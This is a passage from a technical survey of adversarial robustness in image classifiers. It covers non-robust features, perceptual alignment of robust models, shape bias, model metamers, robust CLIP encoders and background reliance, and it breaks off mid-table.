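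Another difficulty lies in the definition itself. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked with linear features f(x) = a·x/s, where a is a list of weights, one per pixel value, and s scales the variance to 1. Their usefulness under attack is

E[y·f(x)] − ε‖a‖\*/s

Here ‖a‖\* is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change a·x (for an ℓ∞ attacker, the sum of the absolute weights). Goh found two ways to make the first term large and the whole expression negative. One is to add up many weak, fragile features, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. The other is to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile one that is unrelated to the label. Suppose the robust feature has a usefulness of 0.9 and an attacker can shift it by 0.1, while the fragile one has a usefulness of 0 and the attacker can shift it by 5. If the two are uncorrelated and use different pixels,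 their scaled sum has a usefulness of 0.9/√2, or 0.64, and an ℓ∞ attacker can shift it by 5.1/√2, or 3.6. This sum meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although all of its usefulness comes from the robust feature.

The definition does not distinguish the two cases, but the experiment with shifted labels can. In the mixture, an attack would reverse only the useless part. The robust part would still indicate the old class, so a network trained on such images would fail on the test set. Engstrom and colleagues make this argument in their reply and agree with Goh that the field needs a better definition.

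Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed in the same exchange that models can use predictive patterns that people can't see, even when no one is attacking the models. They removed everything except the finest detail from ImageNet photographs, so that people saw only grey, and trained models that still classified 50% of the images correctly among a thousand classes. They consider non-robust features one case of a familiar problem, in which models use superficial patterns that stop being predictive when the images change. On this view, adversarial training replaces some superficial patterns with others. It made models more resistant to disturbances of fine detail but reduced their accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result on fine detail and agreed that small ℓp perturbations are only a small part of what models should withstand.

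*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that even the initial sceptics replicated and extended most of the findings. Their work did not settle how common each kind of attack is or what the non-robust features consist of.

### How many attacks exploit real patterns?

Crawford and colleagues estimated the shares by checking whether an attack on one network also affects others. They trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs for each image before and after the attack. They then divided the change in average output by the typical difference in output between unaltered images of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the attack shifts the other networks' average output as much as a real change of class typically would, and a score near 0 means that the attack exploits an error in one network.

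For a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255 scored below 0.1, compared with only 0.2% at the usual budget of 8/255. Very small attacks therefore rely mostly on errors, but ordinary attacks at 8/255 almost always use patterns that other networks have learned too. The score does not distinguish a pattern in the data from a flaw that every network of this design shares, so 0.2% may be somewhat too low an estimate of how many attacks at 8/255 rely on errors.

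Adversarial training affected both. It raised the average ℓ∞ change needed to alter the shared patterns from 0.013 in a standard network (about three colour levels) to 0.051 (about thirteen). Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, reduced the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% but left that average change at 0.013. A model can therefore have fewer errors without more robust features.

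*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, the way networks store more features than they have dimensions.

### Fragments of visible things, or separate artifacts?

A non-robust feature might respond to a small part of something people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, or to a dataset artifact unrelated to the animal. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many non-robust features are of the first kind, which they describe as entangled with robust features. To test this, they combined the two experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained classifiers on perturbed, relabelled images, so that only non-robust features were useful, and tested them on images rebuilt from a robust network, which should contain only robust features. If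 the two kinds of feature were independent, accuracy would be no better than chance.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained with random labels scored between 21% and 24% on images rebuilt from adversarially trained networks, about twice the chance level of 10%. Leakage of robust features could explain that, so the result for the classifier trained with a fixed change of labels matters more. That classifier scored between 11% and 14%, only slightly above chance, but it had learned to link robust features with the wrong classes, which should have pushed its score below chance. On nine animal classes from ImageNet, where chance is 11.1%, it scored between 22% and 24%.

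The test depends on the rebuilt images containing only robust features, and the results of Crawford and colleagues cast doubt on that. The classifiers may have responded to non-robust patterns left over from the rebuilding. Crawford and colleagues favour entanglement as the explanation for why such patterns are so hard to remove. If a robust feature is made up of many fragile ones, an image cannot contain the robust feature without the fragile ones.

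Li and colleagues proposed a stricter test of whether non-robust features are real, arguing that a real feature should help with many kinds of learning, not just with predicting labels. They trained models in four ways on images rebuilt from robust and from standard networks. One way was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels, the model had to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches or remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each model's internal activity and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with labels but only 0.141 with noise removal. Adversarial examples also transferred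 well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. The low ratios show only that the methods that train without labels do not pick up these features. An image rebuilt from a standard network still looks like its random starting picture, and a model trained without labels is likely to learn that visible picture and ignore the faint pattern on top of it. The faint patterns may still predict the class, and the accuracy on ordinary test images after training with labels is evidence that they do.

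### What a model gives up

If non-robust features are useful, a model that stops using them should become less accurate on unchanged images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared standard and adversarially trained networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A standard ResNet-50 classified 76.15% correctly. Versions adversarially trained with ℓ2 perturbation budgets of 0.5, 1 and 3 classified 73.2%, 70.4% and 62.8% correctly.

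With a budget of 1, the robust network failed on 5,002 images that the standard network classified correctly, but it correctly classified 2,140 that the standard network got wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine detail misled the standard network on these 2,140. When they filtered out the fine detail, it classified 31.8% of them correctly. Some of this recovery is due to how the group was defined, because the standard network started with zero accuracy on these images and any disturbance could only improve it. Cropping 2% from the edges also moved about a third of the images out of the group and a similar number of others into it, as one would expect if many of them were borderline cases.

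Adversarial training can lower accuracy more on medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with random labels on five sets of small medical images. Networks trained only on the perturbed, relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. Some of this accuracy may come from leakage, since the labels were random. Adversarial training at 4/255 lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 2 to 12 percentage points, including a drop from 88.55% to 76.08% on the tissue slides. The lost patterns could be fine structure in diseased tissue or traces of the equipment that made the images. Accuracy on a test set from the same source cannot distinguish these, because both would raise it.

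On images degraded by blur, noise, compression and similar changes, the robust models did better on four of the five sets. Average accuracy rose from 24.89% to 45.78% on the tissue slides and from 27.72% to 60.90% on retinal scans. Mouton and colleagues note that training on degraded images might narrow this gap.

With enough training images, a model can recover most of the clean accuracy it loses by giving up non-robust features. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' robust network comes within two points of the clean accuracy of Ilyas and colleagues' standard network.

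## Do robust models pick out what people pick out?

The idea that robust models respond to images somewhat as people do began with plots of their gradients. In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues plotted, for each pixel of an image, how much the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The plots for standard networks looked like noise, while those for adversarially trained networks showed edges and other features that a person would notice. Researchers call gradients of the second kind perceptually aligned.

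### Input gradients

An input gradient gives, for each colour value in an image, the rate at which the network's output, or its loss, changes as that value rises. To compute it, a program runs the image through the network, stores the signal in every unit, and then works back from the output. It multiplies the rates of change along each path and adds the products for all the paths that lead to the same colour value. Ordinary training uses the same backward pass to find how the loss depends on the weights, and PGD uses it at every step of an attack.

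Take a network with three pixels and the score

s = 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 2·max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1)

For the image (0.8, 0.3, 0.4), the first unit's signal is 0.5. The second unit is off because 0.3 + 0.4 is less than 1, and it stays off if any pixel changes slightly. The gradient is therefore (3, −3, 0), and a plot of it would show the first two pixels clearly and leave the third blank.

A small attack raises the loss in proportion to the size of the gradient, so adversarial training penalises large gradients. In the same way, an attack lowers a linear classifier's score in proportion to the size of its weights. The gradients can't all shrink to zero, because the score must still differ between classes, and the penalty is smallest when the network is sensitive mainly where the classes differ most. Suppose the score has to differ by 1 between pictures with and without a cow. If a pixel on the cow's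 outline differs by 0.5 between the two, a weight of 2 is enough, but a pixel that differs by only 0.01 would need a weight of 100. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 shifts the score by 0.06 in the first case and by 3 in the second. Large gradients therefore remain mostly at high-contrast places that differ between classes. These are often the edges of the object, but they could also include a sharp horizon behind the cow.

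### Pictures made with a classifier

In 2019 two papers from the same group at MIT turned this observation into a broader claim about what robust networks learn. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took pairs of unrelated photographs and applied the method Ilyas and colleagues had used to rebuild their training images. They adjusted the first photograph until its representation, the activity in the network's last layer before the output, nearly matched the second's.

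When a photograph was adjusted until a standard ResNet-50's activity was almost the same as for a second photograph, it usually still looked like the original. With a robust ResNet-50, the adjusted photograph came to resemble the second one, and the pixels had to change much more than in the changes the network was trained to resist. The method also worked for images of classes that were absent from the training data and for structured random patterns.

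Engstrom and colleagues also changed images to maximise the activity of one unit at a time. In robust networks, this produced recognisable features, and the same unit produced the same kind of feature from different starting images. In standard networks, the results were mostly meaningless to people. Like Tsipras and colleagues, Engstrom and colleagues explain the difference by noting that people also ignore small pixel changes. They describe robustness as a prior, an assumption built into training about which features to learn. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, later trained a simple second network to turn representations back into images. It produced better reconstructions from robust representations than from standard ones.

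In the other paper, *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated new images using only a classifier. They drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to the pictures of one class, then ran PGD to raise that class's score. The results looked like dogs, birds and other objects. With small variations, the same procedure filled in missing parts of photographs and turned sketches into realistic animals.

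Such pictures need careful interpretation, because two measures of their quality gave conflicting results. The Inception Score uses a separate classifier to rate generated images, and it is high when that classifier gives confident and varied answers. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and should be low, was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so the classifier behind the Inception Score was probably overconfident about them.

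The pictures show that a robust network's score for "dog" rises when dog-like features appear, but they don't show which features the network needs to recognise a dog in an ordinary photograph. Santurkar and colleagues could also use single units to add grass or sky to a picture, so the recognisable features included backgrounds. When they trained ℓ∞-robust classifiers to tell horses from zebras, they found that the classifiers relied on the background instead of the animal.

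### Insensitivity to changes that no photograph would show

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains the gradients without assuming that robust networks have human-like features. It treats photographs as lying on a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel patterns. Some small changes to a photograph, such as a dog turning its head slightly, stay on this surface and give another plausible photograph. Most other small changes, such as random speckle, lead off it. If only changes along the surface affect a model's output, its gradient will look like a plausible change to a photograph.

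The off-manifold share of a model's sensitivity to small noise equals the off-manifold share of its gradient's squared length. Small noise u changes the output f by about ∇f·u, where ∇f is the gradient. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². If the noise is restricted to directions off the manifold, the average is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. Dividing the second average by the first gives the share, ‖∇f_off‖²/‖∇f‖². For example, if the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 4 off it, the share is 16/25, or 64%. If training reduces the off-manifold length to 1 and leaves the other at 3, the share falls to 10%.

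Robust training should have this effect because it penalises sensitivity in every direction, while only sensitivity along the manifold helps to tell photographs apart. Srinivas and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity off the manifold fell steadily, while sensitivity along it at first stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point both fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

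They also compared the gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned what photographs look like. The resemblance was greatest at an intermediate level of robustness, so making a network more robust does not always make its gradients more human-like. Very robust networks were inaccurate, and their gradients looked less like parts of real images.

The theory provides little evidence about whether a network identifies a cow by the animal or by the meadow behind it. Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of it. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier follow the signal. In a test with handwritten digits and an unrelated letter "A" in each picture, a robust network was far less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the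 digit, and the gap was larger than for a standard network. But a meadow that usually appears with cows carries information about the label, so it is part of the signal. A robust model that relied on the meadow could have gradients that look as natural as those of a model that relied on the cow. Aligned gradients are good evidence that a model ignores changes no photograph would contain, but they don't reveal much about which visible features it uses.

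Srinivas and colleagues support the claim that robust training removes off-manifold sensitivity first with the argument above and their measurements, but they have no rigorous proof of it.

### Shape and texture

Putting two cues in conflict shows more directly which one a network uses. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) did this in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, using 1,200 images in which an object has the texture of something else, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They compared standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The adversarial training used perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 3.

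The standard networks' labels matched the shape rather than the texture in 22% to 26% of cases (24.56% on average), compared with 65% to 70% for the robust networks (67.08% on average). These percentages exclude images whose label matched neither, which made up 27% to 44% of the set, depending on the network.

Chen and colleagues then removed one cue at a time from ImageNet photographs. They destroyed shape by cutting each picture into a grid of equal patches and shuffling them. They destroyed texture by repainting pictures in random artistic styles, reducing them to pure black and white, or keeping only the silhouettes. They also tried 15 common corruptions, such as noise and blur. They tested each pair of networks only on photographs that both had classified correctly before the change, so all the accuracies below start from 100%.

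| Network | Shuffled patches | Random styles | Black and white | Silhouettes | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 34.59% | 6.31% | 20.08% | 7.72% | 35.06% |
| AlexNet, robust | 16.92% | 9.11% | 35.25% | 9.30% | 44.94% |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 49.74% | 13.74% | 43.48% | 10.17% | 58.27% |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 31.15% | 12.54% | 44.55% | 24.12% | 38.76% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 58.04% | 10.68% | 16.96% | 3.95% | 56.92% |
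| ResNet-50, robust | 34.46% | 15.62% | 53.89% | 22.30% | 48.80% |

All three robust networks lost more accuracy than their standard versions when the shapes were removed. They mostly did better without texture, although robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse than standard GoogLeNet on the random styles. Two of the three handled common corruptions worse, so using shape more did not make the networks reliable on altered images in general. Even the best robust network recognised fewer than a quarter of the silhouettes.

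### What the neurons detect

Chen and colleagues found that robust networks have fewer neurons that respond to objects such as dogs, cars and people than standard ones, though one might expect more if robust networks recognised objects as wholes. A "neuron" here is a channel, one filter applied at every position in the image. They used Network Dissection, which compares the places in an image where a neuron is active with regions that people have outlined and named. The method covers about 1,400 concepts, from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes, and labels each neuron with the concept it overlaps best.

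Robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard version, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer detectors of object parts. Robust AlexNet had 28% fewer object detectors. It lost 30 neurons that detected dogs, 13 for cats and 11 for people, and gained 40 for sky and 12 for ceilings. Individual neurons also responded to fewer concepts, an average of 22.43 instead of 26.07.

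Robust AlexNet and GoogLeNet also had smoother filters than their standard versions. Chen and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. From standard to robust models, the mean fell from 110.20 to 63.59 in AlexNet and from 36.53 to 22.79 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.35 to 19.96. The smooth first-layer filters of robust AlexNet blocked random pixel noise almost completely, while the first-layer filters of standard AlexNet let it through to later layers.

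Chen and colleagues switched the neurons off one at a time and counted how many answers changed on the images with conflicting cues. In standard AlexNet, switching off a texture detector changed nearly twice as many texture-based answers as shape-based ones. In robust AlexNet, the two effects were about equal. The robust network therefore recognises shapes with neurons that detect simple patterns and also help it recognise textures. Standard AlexNet also has a neuron that can do both. Network Dissection labels it "spiralled", a texture, but it responds to circular patterns in general and helps the network recognise clocks and car wheels by their shape.

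A network can prefer shape without having the concept of an object. It can tell a cat's outline from an elephant's by the arrangement of a few edges and curves, without any unit that stands for "cat". The preference could also rise only because the network has lost access to texture. Suppose a network labels 200 images by shape and 600 by texture, so it chooses shape 25% of the time. If smoothing the input cuts the texture answers to 100 and leaves the shape answers at 200, the shape preference rises to 67%, even though the network is no better at recognising shapes. The silhouette results suggest that GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 also got better at recognising shapes, but AlexNet hardly did.

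Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on restyled images without adversarial training. It classified images by shape 81.37% of the time and, like the robust network, had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors. After further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it classified images by texture 79.7% of the time and had more object detectors again. Across these networks, those that relied more on shape had fewer neurons that detected whole objects.

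Robust networks may have object concepts that Network Dissection misses, because the method gives each neuron a single label. A network could represent "dog" through the joint activity of many neurons that each detect something simpler.

### Transfer to new tasks

Features that describe objects well should also be useful for tasks other than the original one. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this by reusing networks trained on ImageNet on twelve other image datasets, including aircraft, birds, cars, food and textures. In one test, they kept the network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its representations. In the other, they continued training the whole network on the new task.

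When Salman and colleagues kept the networks fixed, the robust ones did at least as well as the standard ones on all twelve datasets, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. The largest gains were on CIFAR-10, from 81.29% to 95.50%, and CIFAR-100, from 60.08% to 81.16%. Gains on the other datasets ranged from almost zero for textures (70.32% to 70.38%) to about seven points for cars (44.54% to 51.35%). When they retrained the whole network, no gain was much above three points, and the standard network was slightly more accurate on flowers and pets.

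How much robustness helped depended on the task. The best ℓ2 training budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most other sets. Salman and colleagues suspected that this was because the sets differ in how much fine detail matters. A network trained to ignore changes of size ε cannot separate two classes that differ by less than ε, and many kinds of bird or aircraft differ only in small details. CIFAR images have little detail to lose, because they are tiny and are enlarged to ImageNet size. When Salman and colleagues shrank the other images to CIFAR size and enlarged them again, the larger budgets worked best for these too. Part of the advantage on CIFAR may therefore arise because the images are blurry, which suits a network that ignores fine detail.

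Shape preference does not seem to explain why robust networks transfer better. Networks trained on restyled images also prefer shape, but the robust networks transferred better than they did on every dataset that Salman and colleagues compared. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the simple, general-purpose detectors they found. If so, good transfer does not show that a network has learned object concepts.

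### Images that a network treats as the same

Engstrom and colleagues judged their reconstructed images by eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested images made by a similar procedure on human participants. They started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of a network as a real photograph did. The network also had to give both images the same label. They call the resulting image a model metamer, after metamers, which are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart. About 20 people in each experiment then tried to identify the object from 16 categories.

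This test detects changes that affect what people perceive but not how the network responds, as when people cannot recognise a metamer. Adversarial training corrects the opposite error, which adversarial examples expose, where a change that doesn't affect what people perceive alters the network's response. A network could stop making that error and still fail this test.

For ten standard networks, people's recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable in every network tested, and training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. But people still failed to recognise many metamers from the late stages of robust networks. Having people choose among 16 categories also inflates the results, since they can often guess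 correctly from a badly distorted picture. Feather and colleagues found similar benefits in networks that recognise spoken words, so the effect is not limited to photographs.

Two comparisons suggest that neither a preference for shape nor the smoothness of the metamers accounts for the improvement. Networks trained on restyled images prefer shape, but people found their metamers as hard to recognise as those of standard networks. When Feather and colleagues forced the metamers of a standard AlexNet to be smooth, people recognised more of them, but still fewer than they recognised from an adversarially trained AlexNet.

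Greater robustness also doesn't reliably bring a network closer to people. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness had only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation (0.31) with how well people recognised the metamers. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust without adversarial training. One filters out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and the other starts with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex. The first had much more recognisable metamers. Adversarial training does make metamers more recognisable, but apparently not through robustness itself.

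Feather and colleagues found that people tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks did too. They conclude that each network ignores some differences that other networks don't, and that the task doesn't require it to ignore. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. In its experiments, late-stage metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable, but images matched to several networks at once could look natural and recognisable, whether the networks were standard or robust.

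The result for standard networks may also depend partly on the method used to find metamers. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search for images that are far from the original photograph but that a network still treats as equivalent to it. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised ordinary metamers. Standard networks therefore ignore some changes that leave an object recognisable, at least to other networks, as well as changes that turn it into noise. The gap between standard and robust networks could be smaller than metamers alone suggest.

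### Do robust networks agree with one another?

If robust networks all learned the features that people use, they should resemble each other. Haydn Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that robust networks do become similar, whatever their architecture or random starting weights. They found that the representations of robust ImageNet networks were much more alike than those of standard ones. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where adversarially trained networks from two families, ResNet and VGG, largely ignored the same changes to an image.

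Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, confirmed part of this and rejected the rest. They compared networks trained at ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 3, using four measures of similarity. On ImageNet, representations became more alike by every measure as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, only one measure showed a significant trend for ordinary images.

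More surprisingly, the more robust two ImageNet networks were, the less often they gave the same label to the same photograph. Lower accuracy leaves more room for disagreement, but Klabunde and colleagues found that it did not fully explain the drop in agreement. They traced the disagreement to the last layer, which turns the representation into a label. When they replaced this layer in robust networks with one trained on ordinary images, the networks agreed more often than standard networks do, but became less accurate and less robust.

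Adversarial training thus seems to make networks represent images more similarly without making them classify images the same way. People's categories depend on both how they represent what they see and what they conclude from it.

### Robust vision-language encoders

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers trained on ImageNet between 2018 and 2023. Many later systems use image encoders trained on much larger and more varied datasets. In CLIP, for example, an image encoder and a text encoder are trained to produce similar outputs for a picture and its caption. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues made several such image encoders robust and tested how closely they matched human judgements of similarity in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025).

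The two methods of adversarial training, TeCoA and FARE, both used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet photographs. TeCoA trains the encoder to match attacked images to the names of their classes. FARE uses no labels and trains the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same output that the original encoder gave the unchanged image.

In the main test, NIGHTS, people judged which of two images was more similar to a reference image. An encoder passes an item if its output for the reference image is closer to its output for the image people chose than to its output for the other image. BAPPS is a similar test with small, distorted image patches.

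| Encoder | NIGHTS | BAPPS |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, original | 85.1% | 69.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, FARE | 91.1% | 74.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, TeCoA | 91.0% | 74.1% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B, original | 87.2% | 68.2% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B, FARE | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B, TeCoA | 92.3% | 74.1% |
| DINO ViT-B/16, original | 90.2% | 71.5% |
| DINO ViT-B/16, FARE | 90.9% | 74.4% |

Robust training improved agreement with people on unattacked images for every encoder, including DINO, which learns from images alone. Without attacks, the encoder would already meet FARE's training goal perfectly, so training would not change it. The improvement from FARE must therefore come from training on perturbed images, not from extra exposure to ImageNet.

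Croce and colleagues also repeated the older reconstruction experiment. They started with a grey image and changed its pixels until CLIP's output matched its output for a photograph. This produced noise with the original encoder, but a recognisable version of the photograph with the robust one. The 2019 findings therefore hold for a larger kind of model that is trained differently.

When Croce and colleagues trained the encoders further on human judgements from NIGHTS, the difference between standard and robust encoders on that test almost disappeared. Standard encoders then scored 94.5% to 95.4%, and robust ones 94.3% to 95.7%. The standard encoders probably already contained most of the necessary information but weighted it too lightly. NIGHTS mixes several kinds of similarity, including pose, colour, shape and the number of objects, so the results do not show whether robust encoders rely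 more on shape, as robust classifiers do.

Both methods brought the encoders closer to people's judgments of similarity but lowered their accuracy on unattacked images across ImageNet and 13 other classification sets. In another test, Croce and colleagues classified each image by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection of ordinary, suggestive and pornographic ones. The original ConvNeXt-B encoder correctly identified 89.4% of the ordinary images and 91.6% of the pornographic ones. The TeCoA version, which had agreed best with people on NIGHTS before the further training, identified 74.2% and 79.0%.

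## Do robust models rely less on backgrounds and other spurious cues?

A network can recognise shapes well and still label a picture "cow" because of the meadow in the background. The direct test is to put the cow somewhere else and see whether the label changes. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) ran tests of this kind on twenty adversarially trained networks. Many of them depended on backgrounds more than standard networks did, and a possible explanation comes from a simple linear model.

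### Why an attack makes extra cues useful

The model predicts a number Y from a list of features X. Y is a weighted sum of the core features plus some noise W:

Y = ⟨X, θ\*⟩ + W

The brackets mean multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Every spurious feature has a weight of zero in θ\*. Spurious features correlate with the core ones but add no information once the core features are known. All the variables are normally distributed with mean zero. With unlimited data, ordinary regression finds θ\* and so gives the spurious features no weight.

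Adversarial training here minimises the average squared error under the worst ℓp perturbation of size ε, which Moayeri and colleagues calculate in three steps:

1. Let r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ be the error on one example without an attack. A perturbation δ changes r by ⟨δ, θ⟩, which can be as large as ε‖θ‖q but no larger. Here ‖θ‖q is the dual norm of the weights, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.
2. The attacker chooses the sign of δ that moves the error further from zero, so the worst squared error is (|r| + ε‖θ‖q)².
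3. The error r follows a normal distribution with mean zero. If its standard deviation is σ, the average of |r| is √(2/π)·σ, or about 0.8σ. The average worst-case loss is therefore about σ² + 1.6εσ‖θ‖q + ε²‖θ‖q².

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the other two penalise large weights. Both penalties depend on the weights' Euclidean length for an ℓ2 attack, their largest absolute value for an ℓ1 attack, and the sum of their absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack.

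Suppose that a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value in the training data. A weight of 1 on the core feature then gives the same predictions as a weight of 0.5 on each, but the penalties differ:

| Attack | Dual norm, all weight on the core feature | Dual norm, weight split equally |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 |

An attacker with a limited ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget has to divide it among the features the model uses, so the attack is weaker when the model uses more features. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full ε at once, so spreading weight across more features doesn't weaken the attack.

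If the features and the noise have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.036 for the core-only model and 0.026 for the split model. Adversarial training therefore favors the split model. If the spurious feature is later no longer correlated with the core feature, the split model's squared error on unattacked data rises from 0.01 to 0.51, while the core-only model's error stays at 0.01.

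A spurious feature can receive weight even when its correlation is imperfect. Under an ℓ2 attack, the penalty pushes the core weight slightly below its ideal value, which leaves an error that a correlated feature can partly correct. A tiny weight b on that feature reduces the loss in proportion to b but adds to the penalty only in proportion to b², so some weight on the spurious feature lowers the total.

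Moayeri and colleagues solved the problem numerically for two core and three spurious features. The spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with the attack budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but the model did not use these features under ℓ∞ attacks. With very large ℓ1 budgets, the share levels off at the proportion of features that are spurious, which is 60% in this case. This happens because the penalty from an ℓ1 attack depends only on the largest weight, so the best defence is to make all the weights equal.

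### Large cues under an ℓ∞ attack

The ℓ∞ result changes when the spurious feature has a larger scale than the core one. If the spurious feature is always three times the core feature, a weight of 1/3 on the spurious feature gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The penalty falls from 1 to 1/3, so the best model ignores the core feature.

More generally, suppose the spurious feature has s times the scale of a single core feature and a correlation of ρ with it. The model gives the spurious feature some weight once s·ρ exceeds 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the spurious feature must be more than 1.25 times as large as the core feature. The attacker can shift both features by the same ε, which matters less for the larger one. A meadow can have this advantage over a cow's outline if its colour differs strongly from the backgrounds of other classes. In simulations by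 Moayeri and colleagues, models also relied more on spurious features under ℓ∞ attacks as the scale of those features and the attack budget increased.

When the correlations were weakened at test time, performance consistently dropped more for models trained on all the features than for models trained only on the core ones.

The linear model has two important limits. It treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, but in a photograph an object's colour and shape share the same pixels. It also can't show adversarial training reducing reliance on spurious features, because ordinary regression in this model doesn't rely on them at all. Real networks given standard training already use backgrounds, so adversarial training could either increase or reduce that use.

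### Tests with swapped backgrounds

The twenty networks came from the collection that Salman and colleagues published for their transfer experiments. They were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, each with five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Moayeri and colleagues compared them with standard versions on four datasets that separate objects from their surroundings.

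ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. In one version, the background comes from another picture of the same class, and in a second version, it comes from a picture of a random class. The background gap is the difference in a model's accuracy between the two versions. Both contain pasted objects, so the gap measures the effect of a misleading background rather than of the pasting.

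Waterbirds combines photographs of birds with photographs of places, and the task is to tell land birds from water birds. According to *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), 73% of the training images show land birds on land and 22% show water birds on water. Only 4% show land birds on water and 1% water birds on land. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network fixed, trained a new last layer on Waterbirds and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

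On the other two datasets, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, they added noise to different parts of ordinary photographs. If noise on the object lowers accuracy much more than noise on the background, the network depends mainly on the object. RIVAL10 has ten classes and outlines of the objects. Salient ImageNet-1M has all thousand ImageNet classes and approximate maps of the core regions.

| Test | Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks | Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks |
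|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Larger background gap than the standard network in 9 of 10 | Larger gap in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Larger gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds in 10 of 10 | Larger gap in 6 of 10 |
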